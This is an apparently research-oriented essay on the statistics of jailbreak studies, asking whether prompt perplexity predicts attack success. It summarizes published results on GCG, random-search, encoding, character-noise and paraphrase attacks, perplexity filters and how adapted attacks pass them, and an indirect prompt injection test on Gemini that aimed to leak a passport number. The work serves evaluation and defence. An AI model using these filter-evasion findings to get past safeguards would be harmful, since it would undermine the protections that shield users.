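Many jailbreak collections reuse the same text for different requests. Twenty prompts that differ only in the request inserted into a long persona story share almost all their words, so they have similar perplexities and often succeed or fail together. Treating them as 20 independent prompts overstates the evidence.

For groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information:

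$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. In an invented example with 400 prompts, 20 from each of 20 templates, and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 60 independent ones.

Suppose that the study finds a correlation of −0.2 between log perplexity and success.

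| | Treated as 400 independent prompts | Treated as 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Test statistic (t) | −4.07 | −1.55 |
| p-value | Below 0.001 | About 0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.29 to −0.10 | −0.43 to 0.06 |

What looked like strong evidence is now compatible with no relation at all.

The figure of 60 assumes that perplexity hardly varies within a template. For a correlation or a slope, the exact reduction in sample size also depends on how similar the perplexities are, and the formula replaces ρ with the product of the two within-template correlations. If perplexities within a template correlate at 0.5, the denominator falls to 3.85 and the effective sample size rises to about 104. The same correlation of −0.2 would then be just significant (p ≈ 0.04). A study should therefore estimate both within-template correlations from its own data.

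Clustered standard errors make a similar adjustment without needing groups of equal size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied them to ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, equivalent to having about one-ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%, so the number of questions per passage alone doesn't determine the size of the correction. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does these calculations for language-model tests.

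Jailbreak data often need clustering by both request and template, because each request appears in several templates and each template contains several requests. Kirch and colleagues' 10,800 prompts come from 300 requests and 36 formats. For a comparison between formats, the number of formats limits the evidence far more than the number of prompts does. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and 20 templates is a fairly low number. Adding new templates would improve such a study more than adding requests to the existing ones.

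### What a study should report

A reader can judge a claimed correlation only if the study discloses how its prompts relate to one another. Besides the scoring model, the judge and the number of attempts, a paper should report:

- the number of requests, attack families, templates and target models, as well as the total number of prompts
- the range of perplexity and the success rate within each family, which reveal how much the families overlap
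- the correlation in the pooled data next to the estimate within families, with separate results for each target
- the full regression formula, including which baselines are random effects and whether the perplexity slope can differ between families
- standard errors clustered by template and request, with the number of clusters
- how well the relation predicts success in a family left out of the fit
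- every scoring method, subgroup and outcome that the authors tried, and any correction for multiple tests

The paper should also state how widely its conclusion is meant to apply. *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. A claim about fluent jailbreaks in general therefore needs more evidence than a claim about these 100 jailbreaks.

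A null result should be reported with the effects it rules out. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), which studies attacks that plant content for AI search tools to find, is a useful model. It uses equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit set by the researcher. For three of the factors it examined, including the choice of model, the tests ruled out a twofold change in the odds, but the paper adds that smaller effects remain possible.

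The limit has to refer to a stated range of perplexity. Going from a perplexity of 20 to 2,000 takes between six and seven doublings. Over that range, an interval of 0.9 to 1.2 for the odds ratio per doubling allows the odds to halve or to more than triple, even though the interval looks like a tight null result.

Much of this checking requires data on individual prompts. Publishing jailbreaks in full can help attackers, but researchers can leave out the text and publish a table of each prompt's perplexity, token and byte counts, request number, template number, attack family and outcomes. Others could then refit the regression, recalculate the effective sample size and look for a reversal.

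## Accounting for filters and for attacks built to pass them

Matching and regression can only compare the prompts in a sample, and adversarial prompts are never a random sample of text. Attackers keep the wordings that work, and some also require them to pass a perplexity filter. Researchers then choose which attempts to publish. Each of these choices can create a correlation between perplexity and success, even if the target model is equally vulnerable to fluent and garbled text.

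### How attacks end up with high or low perplexity

An automated search with no fluency limit selects candidate strings only by their effect on the target model. Most possible token sequences are nonsense, so the strings it keeps tend to be nonsense too. Boreiko and colleagues tested a random-search attack on Llama 2-7B, and its strings had a median perplexity of about 12 million under their count model, measured over eight-token windows. The attack used many token pairs that never occurred in the count model's training text.

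For Llama 3.1-8B, the same attack found strings with more common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish. If so, an attack's perplexity depends partly on how the developer trained the target, which is another reason not to pool prompts that attackers found using different models.

Perplexity filters can have no effect on attacks built with filters in mind. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stealthiness "a key requirement for a practical jailbreak attack", and cites a perplexity filter's failure to stop its attack as evidence of stealthiness. The attack succeeded 98%, 96% and 98% of the time on three models, with or without the filter. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a GPT-2 filter left the success rates of three fluent attacks unchanged at 57%,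 76% and 45%. The success of these attacks need not come from their fluency, because each was designed to succeed, and a fluent method that rarely worked would probably not have become standard.

### The model and the protected system

As an earlier example showed, a filter can reverse the ranking of two kinds of prompt. Suppose now that an experimenter sends 1,000 fluent and 1,000 garbled prompts to a model behind a perplexity filter, with these invented results:

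| | Pass the filter | Succeed | Success rate among those that pass | Success rate among all sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Garbled | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2% |

The model alone is more vulnerable to garbled prompts, but with the filter in place, the system fails ten times as often on fluent ones. At these compliance rates, garbled prompts would succeed more often than fluent ones only if more than half of them passed the filter.

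The same reversal appears in Boreiko and colleagues' results for Llama 2-7B. When they put the prompts from random search and PAIR through a perplexity filter, random search's success rate fell from 82% to zero, while PAIR's stayed at 4%.

The 40% in the invented example may also not hold for garbled prompts in general, because it comes from the 50 that got through the filter, which are probably the least garbled. The other 950 never reached the model. If the model would have refused them all, garbled prompts have a 2% success rate against it, and if it would have answered them all, 97%. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by sending every prompt to the model and recording separately whether the filter would have blocked it. They can't do this with a commercial service whose filters they can't switch off, so results from such a service describe the model and its filters together.

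### What a collection leaves out

Even without a filter, a collection of prompts can show a correlation between perplexity and success because of which prompts were left out. Suppose a researcher tries 100 fluent prompts and 100 garbled ones, and 20 of each succeed. The researcher keeps every fluent prompt in case it is useful later, but only the garbled prompts that worked. The published collection then contains 100 fluent prompts with a 20% success rate and 20 garbled prompts with a 100% success rate.

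In the full set of 200 prompts, the correlation between being garbled and succeeding is zero. Among the 120 that remain, it is 0.63. Collecting more prompts or adjusting for length or attack family would not remove this selection effect, which could appear even if the two kinds of prompt had the same length and contained the same requests.

Weighting can help if the researcher kept some of the garbled failures and recorded how they were chosen, but it can't account for failures that had no chance of being kept. If a random 8 of the 80 failures stayed in the collection, the apparent success rate of garbled prompts would be 20 out of 28, or 71%. Counting each of those eight failures ten times brings the rate back to 20%.

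Archives that contain only successful jailbreaks don't show how often each kind of prompt succeeds. An archive of every success against the protected system in the earlier example would hold 200 fluent prompts and 20 garbled ones. About 91% of it would be fluent, although the model was more likely to answer the garbled prompts that reached it. Because the archive would contain no failures, nobody could use it to calculate a correlation between perplexity and success.

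A study that runs its own search can prevent this by deciding beforehand which prompts to save. For instance, it could keep the final prompt from every run, whether or not that prompt succeeded. Saving only the best prompt from each run would be less informative, because the prompts the search rejected might have had quite different perplexities.

### An early test against informed attackers

In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker knows about the filter. They first tested ordinary GCG suffixes, which succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco, 79% on Vicuna, 70% on Falcon, 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM. Their plain filter let through at most 1% of these prompts on any model, and their windowed filter let through none.

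The filters also blocked harmless text. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter stopped 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter stopped 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one in ten legitimate queries and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

They then gave the search a second goal, low perplexity, and varied its weight. At one moderate weight, almost all the attacks got past the plain filter but only about 20% got past the windowed one. At that weight, the attacks worked about as often as harmful requests with nothing added. With more weight on low perplexity, they worked less often than those plain requests.

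Suffixes may not need high perplexity to work. Jain and colleagues stress that the search methods of the time were poor at optimizing for attack success and low perplexity together, so there might have been effective suffixes with lower perplexity that the search missed. Their follow-up test gives slight evidence for this. Across three suffix lengths, success ranged from 32% to 52%, and the share passing the windowed filter ranged from 17% to 32%. The length with the highest success rate also passed most often.

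If low-perplexity suffixes are less effective, limiting attackers to them protects the model to some extent. If they are only harder to find, a better search will remove that protection.

### Limiting perplexity within the same attack

Boreiko and colleagues tested stronger searches in 2025. Their filter used the count model built on a trillion tokens and rejected a prompt if any eight-token window had a perplexity above 38,276. They chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, and about the same share of prompts in a separate set of instructions also passed.

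They ran five attacks on ten open models, including seven Llama and Gemma models released in 2023 or 2024 with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The 300 requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and every model received the same cautious system prompt. They ran each attack once without a limit and once in a version that had to stay under the threshold. The table gives average success rates across the ten models, and its middle column covers the original prompts after filtering.

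| Attack | No limit | Original prompts, filtered | Attack adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The published average for filtered GCG is 9%, but the results for the ten models average about 1%, so the table uses that figure.

The last column shows that the attacks the filter stopped were mostly ones that weren't designed to pass it, so the middle column alone overstates how well the filter works against garbled attacks. GCG and random search, which produce the strangest text, still beat the three attacks that aim for fluency.

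#### Why this is close to an intervention

In most jailbreak data, perplexity varies along with the request, the attack method and the target. Here the researchers set a limit on perplexity and kept the requests, targets, system prompt and judge the same. Comparing the first and last columns within a row therefore avoids the main problems of comparing a garbled attack family with a fluent one.

For random search on Llama 2-7B, the limit also lowered median perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045 under the count model, and from 784,487 to 56,338 under Llama 2 itself. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63%. If lower perplexity caused the whole drop, each halving of perplexity under the count model cut the odds of success by about 11%.

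The limit's effect differed widely between models. It lowered random search's success rate by 15 points on Llama 3-8B, by one point on Llama 3.1-8B, and not at all on Starling-7B. Some success rates rose. For example, PAIR's rose from 2% to 5% on Llama 3.2-1B. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

But the experiment limited the search rather than changing the perplexity of a fixed prompt, so the strings found under the limit may have differed from the originals in other ways. A drop in success could also mean that the search had become harder, the same ambiguity as in Jain and colleagues' results. On the other hand, Boreiko and colleagues tried several adapted versions of each attack and reported only the best, which would tend to make the drop look smaller.

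#### What the loose threshold leaves open

A limit that passes 99.9% of ordinary text is very permissive. The median of 36,045 lies just below it, and the adapted strings still read as garbled. The experiment therefore compares extremely strange text with somewhat less strange text, and can't show what would happen if the same attacks had to produce fluent prose.

Nearly all of the successful prompts from BEAST and PAIR already passed the filter, so the limit could change very little. Their flat success rates of 10% and 13% therefore don't show that perplexity has no effect.

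#### What the template leaves open

Random search is the strongest attack in the table, but much of its success may come from its fixed template, which people wrote by hand. The adapted attack also starts from a template, which could keep its success rate high under the limit. Boreiko and colleagues mention that an attack using a ready-made template takes more effort than it appears to, but their published comparison doesn't include the template without an optimised string, so it doesn't show how much the string adds.

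GCG is the cleaner test of the two because it has no template. Its average success rate fell by only four points, but it started much lower than random search, so its relative drop was larger, at about 14% compared with 8%. On Llama 2-7B, GCG's success rate fell by a third, from 36% to 24%.

### Stricter limits and a different scorer

Boreiko and colleagues also tested a tighter limit, using random search on Llama 2-7B and the first 50 requests. The attack succeeded on 90% of the requests with no filter and 62% under the standard limit. Under the tighter limit, which passed only 95% of ordinary text, it succeeded on about 25% at most.

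Attack success therefore fell steadily as the permitted perplexity fell, which is better evidence of a relation than a single comparison. But, as before, the search may have missed strings that would have worked. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may not be the best possible under tight limits.

Another of their tests makes it less likely that low-perplexity strings are simply ineffective. They sent the prompts generated against Llama 2-7B at different thresholds to six other models, including GPT-4o and a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each request, they used the prompt that the search had scored best, even if it hadn't worked on Llama 2. Success stayed high at every threshold on most of these models, so the steep decline on Llama 2 with less garbled strings doesn't hold for models in general. The prompts' template could also explain why they kept working.

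A stricter threshold would also block more harmless text. Blocking 5% of ordinary text would annoy users, and longer prompts would be blocked more often because the threshold applies to each short window. If each window independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 40% of harmless prompts with ten windows would be blocked. The actual share would be lower because neighbouring windows in real text are related.

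The count model's filter might have been unusually easy to pass, so Boreiko and colleagues repeated the attack with Llama 2 itself scoring windows of each prompt, again with a threshold that passed 99.9% of ordinary text. The success rate was still 62%. All the resulting prompts also passed a self-perplexity filter applied to the whole prompt.

Because 62% is 31 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for each result runs from about 48% to 74%, so the two filters could still differ by a fair amount. The median attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation under self-perplexity as under the count model, partly because every candidate had to go through a neural network. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that self-perplexity can make a model seem more robust than it is, since an attacker who fails with a small compute budget can succeed with a larger one.

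Jain and colleagues found that suffixes optimised for low self-perplexity lost their effect on models with fairly weak safety training. Two years later, a different attack kept most of its effect under a self-perplexity limit on a model with stronger safety training. The limits and attacks weren't identical, and its template helped the newer attack. Still, the newer result shows that prompts don't always have to exceed such a limit to succeed, so a general rule of that kind can't explain the earlier failure.

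### Google's filter tests on hidden instructions

The same issues arise with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter against such attacks. The attacks were meant to make Gemini send a user's passport number to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini made the right function call with the right number, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

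The Beam Search attack produced partly garbled injected text, while Actor Critic and TAP produced ordinary language. The first two columns below show how much of each kind the filter detected on Gemini 1.5 when it was set to flag 1% of harmless emails. The other columns show attack success on Gemini 2.0 in a calendar task, counting only the most successful injected text from each attack.

| Attack | Detected, 1.5 Flash | Detected, 1.5 Pro | Success, no filter | Success, filter added later | Success, attack built against the filter |
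|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (garbled) | 75% | 68.75% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic (fluent) | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (fluent) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The detection rates differ between garbled and fluent text as expected, but they may be based on few examples. Each attack produced fewer than 20 injected texts in the main Gemini 2.0 experiment, and 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. If the sample was 16 texts, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 44% to 86%.

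A filter detected most garbled attacks on Gemini 1.5 but barely reduced the success of such attacks on Gemini 2.0. The two results come from different models and tasks, and they also use different measures. If a filter blocks 12 of 16 injected texts and one of the remaining four works almost every time, the detection rate is 75% and the best success rate is still close to 100%. An attacker who can reuse one good text cares about the best success rate. A study of perplexity needs the results for all 16 texts, because the success rate of the best remaining one is weak evidence about the others.

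The same way of counting may explain the drop for Actor Critic, whose fluent text Shi and colleagues didn't expect the filter to catch. If the filter scored only the injected text, it would have blocked a given text in every test conversation or in none. The 65.4% could then be the success rate of the best text that passed, after the filter had blocked one with a higher rate.

Two of the attacks did worse when the attacker built them against the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave the search a less useful signal. An informed attacker could use the earlier texts instead, so the higher of the last two columns is the better guide to the system's weakness. The higher figure is 97.8% for the garbled attack and 75.0% and 99.8% for the fluent ones.

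#### False alarms and window length

Shi and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 spam emails. They expected more false alarms on text containing code, web links or mathematics, which naturally has high perplexity, but they didn't measure how many. The false-alarm rate could therefore be well above the 1% they set for the filter if it is used in an assistant that reads technical documents.

Scoring windows of text helped. With 20-token windows, the filter detected 81% of garbled attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Shi and colleagues found that this length worked best of those they tried, but it worked worst in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's experiment on suffix attacks, so the best length may depend on the collection of attacks.

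#### When training changes the relation

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Shi and colleagues built new attacks against the trained model and ran them without any filter. In the calendar task, the success rate of garbled attacks fell from 98.6% to zero, but TAP's fluent attacks still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%.

In this task, garbled and fluent attacks worked about equally well on Gemini 2.0, but only fluent ones worked on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly explains why fluent attacks still worked. A correlation between perplexity and attack success measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next, even when neither has a filter.

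### Whether such filters are still in use

Perplexity filters remain available to developers. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents two such checks in NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety controls to chatbots. Both use a large version of GPT-2 but flag opposite things.

The first check flags a prompt if the text at its start or end has a perplexity above about 1,846. NVIDIA reports that this check detects 49 of 50 GCG attacks and wrongly flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the check was guaranteed to detect 49 of them. It could detect a smaller share of new attacks.

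The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100, so the check flags it for being long and predictable. On NVIDIA's data, the check detected 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts. NVIDIA warns that both checks produce many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

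A system that runs both would block very strange prompts along with long, very predictable ones. Attacks might then succeed most often at moderate perplexities, and a single correlation coefficient could be near zero even if perplexity and success were strongly related. Plotting the success rate across the whole range of perplexities would show the relation.

The checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. If the server that runs them is unreachable, NeMo Guardrails logs the failure but lets the request through. Experimenters should record whether the filter ran on each prompt, because otherwise they may unknowingly include results from the model alone.

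NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends perplexity checks as an alternative that takes less compute than having a language model inspect every prompt. This shows that developers can easily use perplexity filters, but it doesn't show how many do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of more than 40 safeguards, describes a shift in defence research from simple perplexity detection to methods that assess the meaning of a prompt and, more recently, the intent behind it.

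Researchers still test their attacks against perplexity filters in 2026, and the filters usually have little effect. In *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a GPT-2 filter lowered the success rate of a template-based attack by 2 to 8 percentage points. Without the filter, the rate was 100% on the models with published baselines. The filter in the audit by Pratap and colleagues flagged nothing.

Filters that assess meaning have a larger effect on fluent attacks than perplexity filters do. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, a perplexity filter left the success rates of three fluent attacks unchanged at 57%, 76% and 45%, while screening the prompts with Llama Guard 3 reduced them to 32%, 33% and 10%. Such a filter could also create a correlation between perplexity and attack success. If it recognised harmful requests more easily in clear prose than in garbled text, it would block more of the fluent prompts, and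 the protected system would look more vulnerable to high-perplexity prompts even if the underlying model weren't.

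## Testing whether perplexity itself changes compliance

Even a fair sample of prompts, sent to a model with no filter, can show only that perplexity and attack success are correlated, not that unusual wording makes the model more or less likely to comply. Several competing explanations make different predictions about how compliance changes as a request's perplexity rises.

### Gaps in safety training

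Wei and colleagues attribute the success of Base64 prompts to a gap in safety training, which they call mismatched generalisation. If they are right, models should refuse less often as wording becomes less familiar.

A test by Wei and colleagues gives modest support to the idea that strange input itself makes a model more likely to comply. GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful requests in plain English and 11 of the same requests under a Base64 attack. But the attack also asked for an encoded answer, and when only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered three.

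In 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested the same idea on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Combining several familiar jailbreak techniques raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the percentages match one and five successful categories out of seven, so they are a poor measure of how often individual prompts worked. The combined prompts also framed the requests differently, and the paper reports no perplexities.

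### Familiar wording and better answers

Unusual wording could also make attacks less useful, because models tend to do tasks better when the instructions are familiar. Gonen and colleagues tested four models with roughly 100 paraphrases of the instructions for each task. On news classification, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for the largest OPT model. But on film reviews, the same model tended to give the correct label a higher probability when the prompt had higher perplexity, with a correlation of 0.35.

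Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlations with performance were weak and mostly not significant. Punctuation may explain part of it. In a translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and performed better. Among those prompts, the correlations between perplexity and performance ranged from −0.28 to −0.38 for the largest OPT model, compared with about −0.45 for all prompts.

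Every prompt in the study was readable. Even the five highest-perplexity prompts for a grammar task had perplexities of only about 25, so we can't extend the results to garbled text. Wei and colleagues' experiment is more informative about much stranger text. GPT-3.5 gave an unclear response to 91% of the Base64 prompts, often because it couldn't follow them.

### Why success might peak in the middle

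A useful harmful answer requires the model both to comply and to understand:

P(useful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(useful answer, given no refusal)

If unusual wording raises the first probability and lowers the second, success may rise and then fall. The figures in this table are invented.

| Perplexity | No refusal | Useful, given no refusal | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
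| 200 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Researchers who studied only the cases in the first two rows would conclude that high perplexity helps attacks, while those who studied only the last three would conclude the opposite.

GPT-4's responses to requests in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, show signs of both effects. Wei and colleagues labelled 20 of the 32 responses unclear. GPT-4 answered five of the other 12 requests, a much higher share than in plain English. Those 12 may have been unusually easy, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

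Attack success may not peak at intermediate perplexity. It will decline from the start if the model's ability to interpret prompts falls faster than its refusal rate, and it may keep rising if the model can interpret even the strangest prompts in the sample.

### Framing and hidden intent

On another view, perplexity is only correlated with whatever makes a jailbreak work. A persuasive argument might make helping seem appropriate, or a metaphor might hide the harmful purpose. Either change could raise or lower perplexity, but the model would comply because of the prompt's meaning.

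*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested 24 requests in ordinary English that had both harmless and harmful uses, such as getting into a locked phone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 62% of them with no context, 33% when the user gave an innocent reason and 71% when the user gave a harmful one. This shows that a stated purpose can change refusal rates a great deal without strange wording. It isn't a safety failure, because a model ought to treat these cases differently. The test was exploratory and used one small model.

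Wei and colleagues' controls point to the same conclusion. GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful requests when given instructions that discouraged it from refusing, but none when given instructions with a similar form and the opposite meaning.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a method that separates a model's internal activity into components, some of which are linked to refusal. When a jailbreak succeeded, these components were much less active than for an openly harmful version of the same request, but their activity changed little when the jailbreak failed.

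But a weaker refusal signal could have more than one cause. Unusual wording might weaken the signal because safety training never covered such wording, or a harmless-looking framing might weaken it at any perplexity. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Wei and colleagues' account "a prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons safeguards fail are still not well understood.

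The explanations differ in what they predict for rewrites of a request that keep its framing and apparent purpose the same:

| Explanation | Refusals as perplexity rises | Harmless tasks as perplexity rises | Useful harmful answers as perplexity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training misses unusual wording | Fewer | No change | More |
| Familiar wording is easier to follow | No change | Worse | Fewer |
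| Both of these | Fewer | Worse | May rise, then fall |
| Framing or hidden intent does the work | No change | No prediction | No change |

### An experiment with matched rewrites

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", in which a change in a prompt's surface form stops the model from refusing even though the harmful intent stays the same. An experiment on perplexity would test whether this one property of the surface form affects compliance when the others stay fixed.

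For example, researchers could take 100 requests and write six versions of each, with perplexities near 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The six versions of a request would be about the same length and belong to the same attack family. The target model would generate ten responses to each version under identical settings, for 6,000 responses in all.

The researchers should choose the versions before seeing any of the target's responses. They should also use a different model to write the versions, as Gonen and colleagues did, so that the target's tendencies don't shape the wording.

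#### Checking that only the wording changed

Raters who don't know the perplexity scores should check that each version asks for the same thing as the original, in the same detail, and that its purpose is equally obvious. If a version sounds more innocent, the experiment tests framing as well as perplexity. At some point the raters will struggle to understand the text, which limits how high the perplexities can go.

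It also matters which words are surprising. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few key words and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. The same calculation would help here. Suppose two 20-token versions of a request have perplexities of 30 and 55, so their total surprisal differs by about 12 nats. If a rarer name for the harmful object accounts for 9 of those nats, three-quarters of the difference comes from the word most likely to trigger a refusal. Some of the rewrites should therefore keep such words and change only neutral ones.

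Rare words, unusual word order and typing errors can all raise perplexity, and an experiment should include more than one of these. If typing errors increase compliance but rare words at the same perplexity don't, the cause is something about typing errors other than their perplexity.

#### Harmless tasks as a control

To measure how much understanding the model loses as perplexity rises, researchers should apply the same kinds of rewriting to harmless tasks with checkable answers.

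Suppose a model gives useful answers to 20% of harmful requests across the whole perplexity range, while its performance on harmless tasks falls from 90% to 60%. If its understanding of harmful requests falls equally, the share it doesn't refuse must have risen from about 22% to 33%. Refusals would have weakened even though the success rate stayed flat.

Harmless tasks also show whether a model rejects a style of prompt regardless of its content. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues put in a role-play format, but it also refused a harmless request in that format, so its refusals don't show that it detected the harm.

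#### Scoring refusals and answers separately

Each response needs two scores, one for whether the model refused and one for how useful the answer was. With a single success label, a refusal looks the same as a failure to understand. Counting every non-refusal as a success would repeat the mistake that inflated the results for translated prompts.

Comparing the quality of only the answers the model gave could also mislead. If the model answers only the mildest requests when they are worded plainly but answers harder ones when they are worded unusually, average quality may be lower for unusual wording even if the model understands it just as well. The harmless tasks avoid this problem.

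Response perplexity is a separate measurement from prompt perplexity. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) found that models' responses had lower perplexity under attack than without it. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), high-perplexity responses were common while an automated attacker was mostly failing and had largely disappeared once training made it more successful. Researchers can use response perplexity to find incoherent answers, but they shouldn't adjust for it when estimating the effect of the prompt. Because the prompt affects the response, the adjustment could remove part of the effect they want to measure.

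#### Allowing for a curve

The analysis should compare versions of the same request and allow success to rise and then fall. One simple model is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{request} + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2, \qquad x = \log_{10}(\text{PPL})$$

If β₂ is negative, the curve peaks at x = −β₁/(2β₂). For example, if β₁ = 4 and β₂ = −1, the peak is at x = 2, which corresponds to a perplexity of 100.

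A fitted curve of this kind always has a turning point, even if success only levels off. Evidence for a peak therefore requires success to rise before the turning point and fall after it, within the range the experiment covered. Reporting the average success at each of the six perplexity levels would make this easy to check.

The number of requests limits the precision. If the difference in success between two levels has a standard deviation of 30 points across requests, 100 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points.

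### Random changes to characters

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) came close to this design for one kind of unusual text. They made 25 random variations of each of 450 harmful requests, either changing about 5% of the characters or inserting a random string of about that length. They tested 17 models, including versions of Llama, Phi and Qwen.

Vega and colleagues found that changes to the prompts raised attack success by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. The requests and their framing stayed the same, and length changed little. However, the changes also affected how the tokenizer split the words, and the study didn't measure perplexity.

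The main comparison also changed the number of attempts. It compared 25 varied prompts with a single response to the original, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. When Vega and colleagues instead sampled 25 responses to the unchanged requests, adding random variations tended to reduce success, although deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from getting 25 different responses, and the unusual spelling may have helped on only some models.

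Judge errors also inflated the gains. Using human labels, Vega and colleagues estimated that counting a prompt as successful after a single flagged response gave a false positive rate of 19.7% for edited characters. Requiring at least three of the 25 responses to be flagged cut this rate to 4.9% but missed more real successes. Under the stricter rule, the gain for edited characters on GPT-4o fell from 14.9 points to 5.3.

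Two other results don't fit a simple effect of perplexity. Lengthening the random strings from 5% to 10% of the prompt should make the prompt stranger overall, but it barely changed success. Changing more of the request's own characters tended to increase success. Vega and colleagues suggest that character changes work better because they disrupt the request's tokens, while a model can ignore a separate block of noise.

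Models without explicit safety training, such as Mistral and Zephyr, also complied more often after random changes. A gap in safety training is a less natural explanation for those increases, although these models refuse some requests.

Safety training can reverse the effect. One version of Zephyr, trained to resist optimised suffixes, complied less often as random suffixes grew longer. It also refused more harmless questions when they had such suffixes, so it had partly learned to reject strange endings. In the audit, character noise raised success on one model but not another. Given both results, there is no reason to expect the same relation on every model.

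### Natural paraphrases

Rewording a harmful request can get a model to comply even when the new wording looks ordinary. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write about 1,000 paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests, with instructions that didn't mention jailbreaking. The table shows results for four of the six models in the main comparison.

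| Target | Original sent once | Original sent 100 times | At least one of 1,000 paraphrases succeeded | Average share of paraphrases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 67% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 53% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 3% | 68% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 40% | 92% | 26.4% |

On GPT-4o, at least one paraphrase turned a refusal into an answer for most requests, but nearly 98% of the paraphrases failed. For 6% of the requests, at least 100 paraphrases worked, while for 33% none did.

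Extra attempts may account for some of the 67%. If every original request had the same chance of success, 3% after 100 tries would become about 26% after 1,000. Judge errors may also have contributed. An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce at least one false success on 63% of requests over 1,000 tries. The low rate for repeated originals suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that on plain refusals, but the paraphrases may have led to more borderline responses.

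The paraphrases sometimes changed what the request asked for. One successful paraphrase turned an instruction to develop malware into a question about whether such malware was possible. That is a milder request, so its success doesn't show that the familiarity of the wording affected the model's response.

Addepalli and colleagues didn't report the perplexity or length of these plain paraphrases, but they did report both for successful questions from a second method. That method started from harmful answers and asked GPT-4o to write questions that would lead to them. For 89% of the requests, at least one question from this method worked on GPT-4o.

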